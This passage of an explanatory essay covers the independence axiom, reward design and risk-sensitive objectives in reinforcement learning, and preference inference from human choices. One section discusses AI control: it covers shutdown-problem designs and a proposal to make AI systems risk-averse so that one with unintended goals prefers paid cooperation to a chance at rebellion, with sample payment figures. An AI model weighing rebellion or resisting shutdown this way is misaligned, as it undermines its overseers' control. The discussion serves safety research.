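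Updatelessness concerns when an agent evaluates its options. It therefore leaves open how the agent evaluates the chances they offer, which is what independence concerns. One updateless agent could use squared weighting, plan to take the million in the two-stage Allais problem and follow through. Another could maximise expected utility, plan to gamble and follow through. If Garrabrant is right, Hammond's argument does not show that the first agent must change, but that is not a reason to be like the first agent rather than the second.

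The essay also discusses a defence of independence that Benja Fallenstein published in 2012. Fallenstein imagines a genie that chooses one complete plan covering every possible situation. He argues that if one of an experiment's two possible results would make an action look more attractive than it does now, and the other would make it look no less attractive, then the action should already look more attractive. This is close to the businessman's reasoning, applied to the value of an action. But the genie could rank whole plans by squared weighting, so the step to independence still relies on a view about how a plan's value should relate to its value after each result.

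### Whether maximising long-run growth breaks independence

*On The Independence Axiom* gives another example of a rational agent that supposedly violates the axiom. The example comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which recommends maximising the rate at which one's wealth grows over time.

Suppose a bet on a fair coin raises your stake by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. If you stake everything each time, your average wealth across all possible runs grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run it shrinks by about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is more than 130 times your starting wealth, while someone with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

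To see what maximising growth implies, let gₜ be the factor by which wealth changes in round t. After T rounds, the growth rate is

(1/T) · ln(W_T / W₀) = (1/T) · (ln g₁ + ln g₂ + … + ln g_T).

If the rounds are independent and follow the same odds, this average approaches the expected value of ln g. Ranking gambles by long-run growth is then the same as ranking them by expected log wealth. This is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so the ranking satisfies independence.

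In Allais's choices, an agent with logarithmic utility takes B and D if it starts with more than about ten cents, and A and C if it starts with less. It never strictly prefers both A and D, which is the Allais pattern. Maximising growth under these dynamics therefore doesn't justify the pattern, although the essay defends both growth maximisation and the pattern.

The agent also doesn't need to be resolute. In the coin game, staking a quarter of one's wealth maximises growth. This remains true after any sequence of wins and losses, so an agent that reconsiders has no reason to change its stake. One commenter on the essay observed that sticking to a plan shows that an agent rejects forward-looking choice only if looking forward would have led it to do something else.

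The essay's author replies that the violation appears when the dynamics change. The theory recommends a linear utility function where gains and losses are added to wealth instead of multiplying it. A common consequence might then alter the dynamics and reverse the agent's preference between two gambles. A rule that switches utility functions in this way can rank two gambles differently even when they give the same chances of the same final wealth, so its preferences do not fit a single expected utility function over final wealth. The preferences may fit one if outcomes are redescribed to include the dynamics, as with any redescription. The author rejects that move as trivial, but still has to show that the switching is sensible. Another commenter pointed out that risk neutrality towards large additive bets exposes an agent to ruin, which is bad for long-run growth.

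The essay also tries to explain Ellsberg's choices by growth, but its mathematics does not support the conclusion. It gives the growth rate as p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f) for an agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds and wins with probability p. This is linear in p, so the average growth over all possible urns equals the growth at the average urn. Uncertainty about the urn therefore does not lower growth at a given stake.

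### Whether exploitation would push AI systems towards expected utility

Some writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, because other agents could exploit them if they didn't. The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that this argument fails, though the way it fails helps to show how we might model such systems. Thornley made a related criticism the same year in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. The theorems that people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, show what follows from the axioms, but not that an agent who breaks one will lose anything.

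Money-pump arguments try to fill this gap, but their conclusion is about what is rational. For Gustafsson, a damaging situation only has to be *possible*. To predict how an AI system will behave, we would need to know that it will meet such situations, that someone will understand its preferences well enough to exploit them, and that it won't refuse to trade. The losses would also have to matter. In the two-stage Allais problem, the sample chooser gives up at most 1.5% of the utility of a million dollars, and only when someone arranges the offers in a particular order.

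The argument also needs the system to choose by looking forward. Gustafsson may be right that a person who overrides her present preference is irrational, but a developer can build a system to follow a fixed policy without settling whether this is rational. Such a system would avoid the pumps while keeping Allais's preferences over policies. Even if exploitation did change a system's behaviour, the system might learn only to avoid certain trades, which is a much smaller change than adopting an expected utility function for every choice.

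Competition might put agents that break the axiom at a disadvantage even if deliberate exploitation does not. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* asked whether, in a free market with many kinds of AI agents, those that obey independence would gradually gain control of more resources. Another replied that the answer depends on how one measures success, since agents that maximise a given measure will tend to do well by it. In the coin game, for example, an agent with linear utility stakes everything each round and has the highest average wealth, but nearly always ends up close to ruin. An agent with logarithmic utility stakes a quarter of its wealth and typically has about 1.9 times its starting wealth after 100 rounds. Both agents satisfy independence, so a market that eliminates the first and rewards the second is selecting for a particular utility function, which doesn't show that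 agents who break the axiom would do worse.

The question affects proposals to keep AI systems under human control. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an unsigned personal essay, notes that some partial solutions to the *shutdown problem*, how to design a capable agent that doesn't resist being switched off, rely on incomplete preferences. Those designs would be unstable if agents had to rank every pair of options to avoid exploitation. Thornley answers that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid paying for what it could have had for free by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson would object that the options it turned down are no longer available and should not affect its choice. But a system that follows Thornley's rule never has to choose against a strict preference, so it avoids the most serious objection to resolute choice. The sample chooser cannot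 use this defence, because she strictly prefers the gamble on tickets 1 to 11.

Finally, the prediction is empty unless it specifies what the utilities are about. A system that keeps every promise, follows every plan or refuses every trade maximises expected utility over *some* description of its whole history. Whether an advanced system will have a stable utility for money, resources or states of the world depends at least as much on its builders' choice of objective and training as on the axioms.

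## Writing an objective for an artificial agent

The designer of an artificial agent has to settle in advance much of what Savage and Allais disputed about people. To build an agent that prefers both A and D, the designer can either define outcomes to include more than money or give the agent a different rule for valuing risky options. The two designs differ in what the agent must remember and in what its planning algorithm must do.

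### Reward, return and the Bellman equation

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from experience which actions bring it *reward*, a number it receives after each step. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *return* is the total reward over a run. Designers often multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally.

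The standard objective is the expected return. Comparing every policy is impractical, since 20 states with two actions each already allow more than a million of them. *Dynamic programming* avoids this by working backwards from the end. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s, with γ = 1:

1. V(s) = max over a and later plans of E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]
2. V(s) = max over a and later plans of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · E[r₂ + r₃ + … | s′] }
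3. V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over later plans of E[r₂ + r₃ + … | s′] }
4. V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

Line 2 separates out the immediate reward and splits the rest by the next state s′. Line 3 uses independence to pick the best continuation in each next state separately. This is valid only if a continuation that is better on its own also makes the whole lottery better, whatever happens in the other states. Line 4, the *Bellman equation*, replaces everything after s′ with a single number.

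Suppose the rewards in the two-stage Allais problem are the sample chooser's utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. After a ticket from 1 to 11, the gamble is worth 10/11 × 1.5 = 1.364 and the million is worth 1, so the algorithm keeps the gamble and replaces that part of the tree with 1.364. The value at the start is 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.364 = 1.04. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, only this last calculation changes.

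With squared weighting, the same procedure gives the wrong answer. It discards the option of taking the million because the gamble is better when evaluated at the second stage, but planning to take the million is better when evaluated at the start. Storing the whole distribution of returns at each state instead of one number would not help, because the procedure would still discard that option.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this is a general problem. Backward planning can find the best policy for an objective in every undiscounted process with a fixed number of steps only if the objective satisfies an independence condition and a *translation* condition. The translation condition requires that adding the same reward to two options never reverses the preference between them. Hammond's assumptions about rational choice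 are therefore also requirements for backward planning to work.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences the hypothesis covers. They start with preferences between probability distributions over *histories*, where a history lists everything the agent observed and did.

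If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, some utility function over histories represents them. One can then define the reward for a step as the increase in utility from adding that step to the history so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, which no practical agent or designer can keep track of.

A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. For example, a fair coin decides whether an agent gets history g or history h, and a ten-minute wait comes before one of them. If γ = 1, the axiom requires the agent not to care which history the wait precedes, even if it much prefers g, because it has a 50% chance of waiting either way. If γ is smaller, the wait multiplies the difference in value between g and h by γ. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if the utility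 of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. In their version, γ can vary from step to step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, separate two assumptions in this result. *Memorylessness* means that the past never changes how the agent ranks its possible futures. Together with the four conditions, it implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Ordinary summed reward requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which makes every multiplier 1. For example, a robot's deliveries might count double after it passes an inspection. The robot ranks future deliveries in the same order before and after the inspection, so its preferences can be memoryless, but they are not additive unless its state records the inspection.

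A designer can break these axioms without having Allais in mind. Bowling and colleagues show this for agents that maximise one reward subject to a limit on the average of another. Suppose a delivery robot must use no more than 10 units of energy on average. Route A delivers 5 parcels for 10 units, and route B delivers 8 parcels for 14. The robot must prefer A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss sends the robot on route C half the time, which delivers 2 parcels for 4 units. Mixing B with C delivers 5 parcels for 9 units on average, while mixing A with C delivers 3.5 parcels for 7. The robot now prefers the mixture with B, because C, which is common to both mixtures, uses little enough energy to bring B within the limit.

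David Abel and colleagues describe a related failure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A designer wants an agent to take different actions in two states but doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. No reward function that depends only on state and action makes these two policies, and no others, optimal, because the reward for an action in one state doesn't depend on the action taken in the other.

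Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if the designer already knows which policy she wants, she can reward the agent for following it. For example, she could reward our agent for taking the million. But then she has solved the problem herself, and the reward gives the agent no way to rank other policies.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss the evidence that people violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They reply that a person's goals are distinct from how she pursues them, so her choices can violate the axioms even if her goals satisfy them. This is close to the mistake view. A designer who favours richer utilities has to change what counts as an outcome, while one who favours a weaker axiom has to change the objective.

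### Putting the refused million into the state

On the richer-outcomes view, winning nothing has a utility of −5 for the sample chooser if she has refused a certain million, and 0 otherwise. A designer can write this difference into the reward function and keep expected return as the objective. The agent's state must then record the refusal until the draw.

The designer must define carefully what counts as refusing. In the second stage of the two-stage problem, the agent can take a certain million whether or not tickets 12 to 100 would have paid anything. If turning it down at that point triggers the penalty, the gamble is worth 10/11 × 1.5 − 1/11 × 5 = 0.909, which is less than 1. The agent then takes the million in both problems, so it carries out its plans but ends up with A and C.

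For the agent to choose A and D, the state must record whether it could have guaranteed itself a million before the first draw. This was possible if tickets 12 to 100 would have paid a million, but not if they would have paid nothing. The gamble is then worth 0.909 in the first problem and 1.364 in the second, so the agent takes the million in the first and gambles in the second. Ordinary dynamic programming finds this policy, and the agent never comes to prefer another. It behaves like Machina's chooser, who still takes into account risks that have passed.

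The state needs only one extra yes-or-no entry for this, which at most doubles the number of states, though ten such entries could multiply it by 1,024. Filling in the entry is harder, because it depends on what the agent *could have* done. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, study goals of this kind, such as always being able to return to the starting point. They prove that an ordinary reward function can express such a goal in any one environment, but no single reward function can do so in every environment, except in trivial cases. The designer must therefore work out the guarantees separately for each environment or give the agent a model it can use to work them out.

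She must also choose the size of the penalty, which is easy to get badly wrong. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under the most risk-averse of these functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk teenage drivers and still count as acceptable.

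### Recording the reward so far

An agent can also be cautious because its utility is curved in total reward. Suppose its utility is the square root of total reward, and it can choose between a certain 36 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If it starts from zero, it takes the 36, which has a utility of 6, because the gamble has an expected utility of only 5. If it has already collected 300, the certain option has a utility of √336 = 18.33 and the gamble has an expected utility of (√300 + √400)/2 = 18.66, so it gambles. The best action in the same state therefore depends on how much reward the agent has already collected.

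Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot, in general, capture this by choosing a reward for each state and action. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. So no reward function can turn the return into its square root or logarithm. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment rules out. In an environment shaped like a tree, where each state has only one possible past, a designer can attach any utility to the end of each branch, but the resulting reward may induce different behaviour in another environment.

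The designer can solve this by including the total reward so far in the state and rewarding each step with √(total after) − √(total before). Over a run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the square root of the final total minus that of the starting total. This makes the state much larger. If the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 on each of 100 steps, the total can take 101 values, though remembering every sequence of rewards would require distinguishing 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

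This agent is cautious but still obeys independence, so it never has Allais's preferences over final totals.

### Changing what the agent maximises

On the weaker-axiom view, the designer leaves the rewards alone and changes how the agent evaluates the distribution of returns. A common choice is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of the distribution. CVaR is a form of rank-dependent utility with utility linear in reward. It gives equal weight to the worst cases and none to the rest. Reinforcement learning researchers call such objectives *distorted means* or *distorted expectations*.

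The designer has to specify only the level or the weights, and the agent doesn't need to know what it could have guaranteed. But its plans can fall apart. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent a reward of 2 on heads. On tails, it chooses between 0 for certain and an even chance of −1 or 2. The objective is CVaR at 50%:

| Plan for tails | Returns seen from the start | CVaR at the start | CVaR after tails |
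|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 2 (50%), 0 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 2 (75%), −1 (25%) | 0.5 | −1 |

At the start, the worst half of outcomes under the gamble is −1 and 2 in equal parts, averaging 0.5, so the agent plans to gamble. After tails, the worst half is −1 alone, so the agent takes the 0. A backward recursion that applies CVaR at each state computes the second row's CVaR of −1, rejects the gamble and misses the best plan.

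The preference at the start also violates independence. If heads pays 0 instead of 2, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of −0.5, so taking the 0 is better. This reversal is the opposite of Allais's, because the agent takes more risk when the common consequence is good. With the sample chooser's utilities as rewards, CVaR alone never ranks both A strictly above B and D strictly above C, at any level. Averaging the expected return with CVaR at 10% produces both rankings, with values of 1 for A, 0.97 for B, 0.055 for C and 0.075 for D.

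Other measures of risk have worse problems. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The agent therefore turns down a free reward whenever it first received 1. This violates stochastic dominance, which rank-dependent objectives never do.

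Weighting by rank can also make sense for a designer who obeys expected utility herself. Someone who uses an agent to search for new algorithms may run it many times and keep only the best result. Bad runs matter little to her, so each run should aim for a small chance of an exceptional result. Ávila Pires and colleagues mention this use and propose a version of CVaR that averages the best cases instead of the worst.

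### Restoring the recursion with a target

In 2011 the mathematicians Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott found a way to plan for CVaR, which Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt. Their method gives the agent a target b and penalises only shortfalls below it. If G is the return and τ the level, the highest achievable CVaR is the maximum over b of

b + (1/τ) · max over policies of E[min(G − b, 0)].

For any fixed target, the inner problem is to maximise an expected utility. The agent can solve it by working backwards as long as its state includes the distance to the target, which changes with each reward. In the coin example, τ = 0.5:

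| Target b | Best action after tails | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Either | 0 |
| 2 | Gamble | 0.5 |
| 3 | Gamble | −0.5 |

The best target is 2, and the formula then gives the CVaR of 0.5 found above. After tails, taking the 0 leaves the agent 2 short for certain. The gamble leaves it 3 short half the time and 0 short otherwise, an average of 1.5, so it gambles, as planned.

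The agent now behaves resolutely without having to override a preference, because its target was fixed at the start. If it recalculated the best target after tails, the target would drop to 0 and the agent would take the safe option. The best target also depends on the common consequence. When heads pays 0 instead of 2, the best target at the start is 0, and the agent plans to take the safe option.

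The same method works for the objective that averages the expected return with CVaR at 10%. In the two-stage Allais problem, the best target is 1 if tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million and 0 if they pay nothing. With a target of 1, the utilities are −4.5 for winning nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.25 for $5 million, so the agent takes the million. With a target of 0, the utilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent gambles.

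The designer who started from the weaker-axiom view thus ends up with an agent that treats "nothing" as far worse in one problem than in the other, much as if she had written in the penalty of 5. On the richer-outcomes view, that penalty has to reflect something she thinks matters about refusing a guaranteed million, whereas on the weaker-axiom view it follows from the CVaR level and the whole decision tree. It therefore changes if a branch the agent never reaches changes.

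### The limits of exact planning

If the state doesn't include the reward accumulated so far, very few objectives allow exact backward planning. Marthe and colleagues prove that, with no discounting and a fixed number of steps, only two continuous objectives do, expected return and *exponential utility*, apart from objectives that rank policies the same way as one of them. Independence narrows the candidates to expected utilities, and the translation condition then rules out all but these two.

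A cautious exponential agent has the utility function u(G) = 1 − e^(−aG), with a above zero. Its attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it has already collected. If it receives a reward r now and G′ later, then

u(r + G′) = (1 − e^(−ar)) + e^(−ar) · u(G′).

This is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's form, with a reward and a multiplier for each step. Exponential utility is therefore memoryless but not additive, which explains how an algorithm can plan for it exactly even though Skalse and Abate show that no ordinary reward function expresses it. Marthe and colleagues note that with discounting, the simple recursion no longer works and the objective has to change from step to step.

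Ávila Pires and colleagues cover many more objectives by adding *stock* to the state and storing a distribution of returns for each enlarged state. Stock is a starting number plus the reward so far. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, their method can optimise any expected utility. For endless discounted tasks, their guarantee requires that discounting never reverses a preference and that the utility function has no infinitely steep parts, which rules out a square root because it is infinitely steep at zero.

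Independence is still needed when the state is enlarged. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if mixing possible situations can reverse a preference under an objective, choosing step by step fails in some environment, even when the agent knows the best possible return distribution. CVaR avoids this failure only because searching for a target turns it into a series of expected-utility problems. Squared weighting is harder because it amounts to an average of CVaRs at every level, so it needs a whole curve of targets.

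| Objective | What the agent must track besides the ordinary state | Planning method |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Nothing | Bellman equation |
| Exponential utility, undiscounted | Nothing | Recursion with multipliers |
| Other utility of the return | Reward so far | Recursion on the enlarged state |
| Penalty for a refused guarantee | What it could have guaranteed | Bellman equation on the enlarged state |
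| CVaR | Distance to a target | Recursion for each target, then a search over targets |
| Squared weighting | Progress towards many targets | Search over whole curves of targets |

Ávila Pires and colleagues also found one objective that their method can optimise although it is not an expected utility. Under this objective, a policy is acceptable only if its return is certain not to be negative, and all other policies are equally bad. Mixing two policies with an unacceptable one can make them equally bad, but never reverses the preference between them. No reward function can express this objective, even if the state includes the stock.

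They tested a neural-network version of their method on small grid worlds and the video game Pong. By changing the starting stock, they could get a single trained Pong agent to aim for different final scores, so stock can serve as an instruction as well as a memory.

Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one. Marthe and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate the return distribution of a given policy and estimate its CVaR, with an error that grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. A designer can therefore train an agent on expected return and check its worst cases afterwards. Some researchers use distorted means during training, even though this isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. According to Marthe and colleagues, doing so sometimes speeds up learning and improves the *expected* return, perhaps because it changes how the agent explores.

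### Risk aversion as a safeguard

Recent proposals for risk-averse AI agents call for curved utility rather than weighted probabilities. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. If it had goals its developers did not intend, it might prefer a good chance of a modest payment for cooperating to a smaller chance of a successful rebellion. According to Forethought, the necessary payments could be as low as about ten cents a day, though there are practical and moral reasons to pay more.

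Weighting probabilities would not make cooperation this cheap. Suppose a rebellion has a 60% chance of winning $1 trillion and otherwise brings nothing. The smallest certain payment that an agent would accept instead depends on why it is cautious:

| Agent | Smallest acceptable payment |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | $600 billion |
| Linear utility with squared weighting | $360 billion |
| Square-root utility | $360 billion |
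| Utility x/(x + $1,000) | About $1,500 |

It takes little to satisfy the last agent because its utility can never exceed 1, however large the prize. An agent with linear utility still wants a fixed share of the prize, even if it weights probabilities. The same is true of an agent with square-root utility, so the proposal depends on utility that levels off quickly, not just on some degree of risk aversion.

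An agent of this kind obeys independence, so it has no reason to pay to avoid information or restrict its later choices. But it needs to keep track of its total resources. If it evaluated every offer as if it had nothing, it would choose $40 over an even chance of $100 a thousand times in a row. It would end up with $40,000, while the gambles would almost certainly have earned it between $45,000 and $55,000. An agent with square-root utility over the total would take the gambles. Thornley and MacAskill want risk aversion to leave well-behaved systems useful, so it matters which total the utility applies to.

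Square-root utility and squared probability weighting rank all single-prize gambles the same way, so training a system on choices such as a certain $40 against an even chance of $100 does not determine which kind of caution it learns.

A further difficulty is that developers can train on small gambles, but the safeguard has to work when the prize is enormous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) use several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously at low stakes, and then test whether it stays cautious at astronomically high ones. If a model has learned a curved utility function, its behaviour at high stakes depends on how that curve continues beyond the training examples. If it has instead learned to favour the more certain option, it may be closer to Allais's prudent person than to the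 agent that Thornley and MacAskill describe.

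## Learning preferences from people who break the principle

Designers who cannot write down what an agent should pursue often have it learn this from people's choices. The agent then needs a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. The usual model assumes that people maximise expected utility apart from random mistakes, which does not fit someone who picks both A and D.

### From choices to utilities

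Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Early algorithms searched for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Most researchers now use a model that allows for slips, called *Boltzmann rationality*. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to

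exp(β · EU(c)),

where EU(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

With only two options this becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which developers use to train language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a score. The probability that people prefer x to y is then

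1 / (1 + exp(−(score of x − score of y))),

so a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high expected score.

This last step assumes that the distances between reward scores reflect preferences among gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the distances between utilities from choices among gambles, whereas a reward model derives them from how consistently people prefer one response to another. If people prefer X to Y 73% of the time, and Y to Z 73% of the time, the model gives the three responses evenly spaced scores. Training then treats Y as exactly as good as an even chance of X or Z, though nobody compared Y with that gamble.

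Boltzmann rationality also leads to wrong conclusions about the sample chooser. B and D each beat their alternatives, A and C, by 0.04 in expected utility, so the model gives B and D the same probability, q. It gives her actual choices, A and D, a probability of (1 − q) × q, which is highest when q is one half. The model therefore fits best if she chooses at random or if her utility for $5 million is 1.1, which makes both pairs a tie. Seeing her make the same two choices a hundred times would not change the best fit.

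An assistant that estimated her utility for $5 million at 1.1 would choose a certain million for her over a 90% chance of $5 million, because the gamble's expected utility would be 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, just below the million's utility of 1. If her utility for $5 million is really 1.5, the gamble's expected utility is 1.35, and squaring the probability lowers its value only to 1.215. She would want the million only if she dreaded getting nothing after refusing it. Her other choices would move the estimate back towards 1.5, but her choices of A and D would keep distorting it.

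### One pattern of choice, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more general problem. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given the reward function. They prove that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that outputs the observed behaviour for any reward function.

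For the sample chooser, the compatible pairs include these:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Money, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 | Maximises expected utility, but errs when one option is certain |
| The same, with −5 for nothing after refusing a certain million | Maximises expected utility without error |
| Money, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 | Squares the chance of reaching each level |
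| Nothing at all | Picks A and D by reflex |
| To avoid money, with utilities of 0, −1 and −1.5 | Minimises expected utility, but errs when one option is certain |

Observing her for longer doesn't solve the problem, because all the explanations still fit even if the algorithm already knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They also adapt a result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the algorithm does on her behalf, it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

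Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Every compatible pair contains enough information to generate her behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The reflex explanation is among the simplest because its program is hardly longer than the shortest one that produces her behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few characters, so the explanation that she wants money is about as simple as the explanation that she hates it and always acts against her own interests.

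Simplicity also doesn't help us choose between the more serious explanations. A programmer could reproduce A and D by adding a line about refused guarantees to the reward function or a line about squared chances to the planner, and neither line is clearly shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about which of Allais's choices were rational. The conjecture is unproved, but the problem doesn't depend on it.

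They conclude that an algorithm needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. The algorithm needs such an assumption for the sample chooser even if it somehow finds the right row of the table. Suppose she does square her chances. Her planner is then the same on both the weaker-axiom view and the mistake view. On the weaker-axiom view, squaring is a reasonable attitude to risk that the assistant should adopt, whereas on the mistake view it is a bias, and the assistant should keep her utilities but maximise their expected value.

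Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. An algorithm would then expect certain kinds of error and give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This would rule out the woman who hates money. It would also count A and D as what the sample chooser wants if she still chose them after careful reflection. In the reflection experiments, however, people's second answers often depended on which argument they had read.

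### An assistant that has to choose for her

Suppose that an assistant has seen the sample chooser pick A and D, and now has to choose between A and B on her behalf. She may or may not find out what it refused. If she never finds out, she won't even know that there was a choice. Suppose also that on the richer-outcomes view, her penalty of 5 comes from a feeling, such as regret. The three views then recommend:

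| View | She will know what the assistant refused | She will never know |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | B (1.04 against 1) | B (1.04 against 1) |
| Richer outcomes | A (1 against 0.99) | B (1.04 against 1) |
| Weaker axiom | A (1 against 0.985) | A (1 against 0.985) |

On the mistake view, she was wrong to choose A, and B serves her better whether or not she finds out. (If $5 million had a utility below 1.1 for her, her mistake would instead be choosing D over C, and the assistant should take A.) On the richer-outcomes view, the assistant should spare her the regret, but she can't regret losing the million if she never hears of it. On the weaker-axiom view, A is the better prospect given how she weighs good and bad results, whether or not she finds out.

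No two rows are the same, so the two cases together separate all three views. One case alone would not, because the richer-outcomes and weaker-axiom views agree on A if she will know, and the mistake and richer-outcomes views agree on B if she will never know.

The table shows what the assistant should do on each view, which may differ from what she would *tell* it to do. Suppose it asks her in advance what to choose if such an offer comes up and she will never hear about it. She should say B if she only fears regret, and she will say A if she weights ranks. But she may also say A if she is making a mistake, since being asked does not correct it. The assistant can therefore use her answer to separate feelings from the other two explanations, but not to distinguish a mistake from a reasonable attitude to risk.

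The result also depends on the feeling. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe a financial adviser who gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. A client who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who objects to the gamble itself has been given something she didn't want, even though she is richer. For her, the richer-outcomes view would recommend A even if she never found out, so the two cases would no longer distinguish that view from the weaker-axiom view.

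The assistant can't avoid the issue by measuring her utilities first, because it can't work them out from her answers without a view about how she chooses. Suppose she is indifferent between a 60% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of $1 million. If she maximises expected utility, $5 million is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If she squares the chances, the same answer makes it worth 0.81 ÷ 0.36 = 2.25. With squared weighting, she still prefers A at that figure, by 1 to 0.993.

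The assistant could try to hedge. If she will know, taking A loses her 0.04 on the mistake view, while taking B loses her 0.01 on the richer-outcomes view and 0.015 on the weaker-axiom view. An assistant that found the three views equally likely would take B, because its average loss is smaller. But averaging losses this way follows expected utility theory, and on the weaker-axiom view not everyone has to do that.

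### What a wrong model of the chooser costs

Skalse and Abate acknowledge in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the usual models of human choice are wrong in most applications, and they set out to find exactly which errors each model can tolerate. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, including when the observed behaviour is slightly off or the model's parameters are wrong. They do not expect anyone to produce a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour, so it matters which errors do harm.

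Some wrong assumptions have very little effect. If an algorithm assumes that β is twice its true value, it will infer differences in utility that are half their true size. Halving every difference leaves the ranking of all gambles unchanged, so the assistant still makes the right choices.

A wrong assumption about how people treat probabilities does more damage. The woman in the earlier example has linear utility but squares her chances, so she ranks single-prize gambles as someone with square-root utility would. An algorithm that assumes expected utility will conclude from such choices that $25 is worth half as much to her as $100, when it is worth a quarter as much. More data of the same kind will never reveal the error.

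An assistant using this algorithm would pay up to $64 to buy her a ticket with an even chance of $36 or $100, although she values it at only $52. If her caution is a mistake, the ticket is worth its average of $68 to her, so $64 is wrong either way. The error also affects choices that involve no risk. For example, the assistant would treat claiming a $25 refund as worth half as much of her time as claiming a $100 refund.

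Some researchers add known biases to the model by hand, and others have the algorithm learn people's biases together with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a handwritten list may leave out important biases. Learning the biases from data brings back the identification problem.

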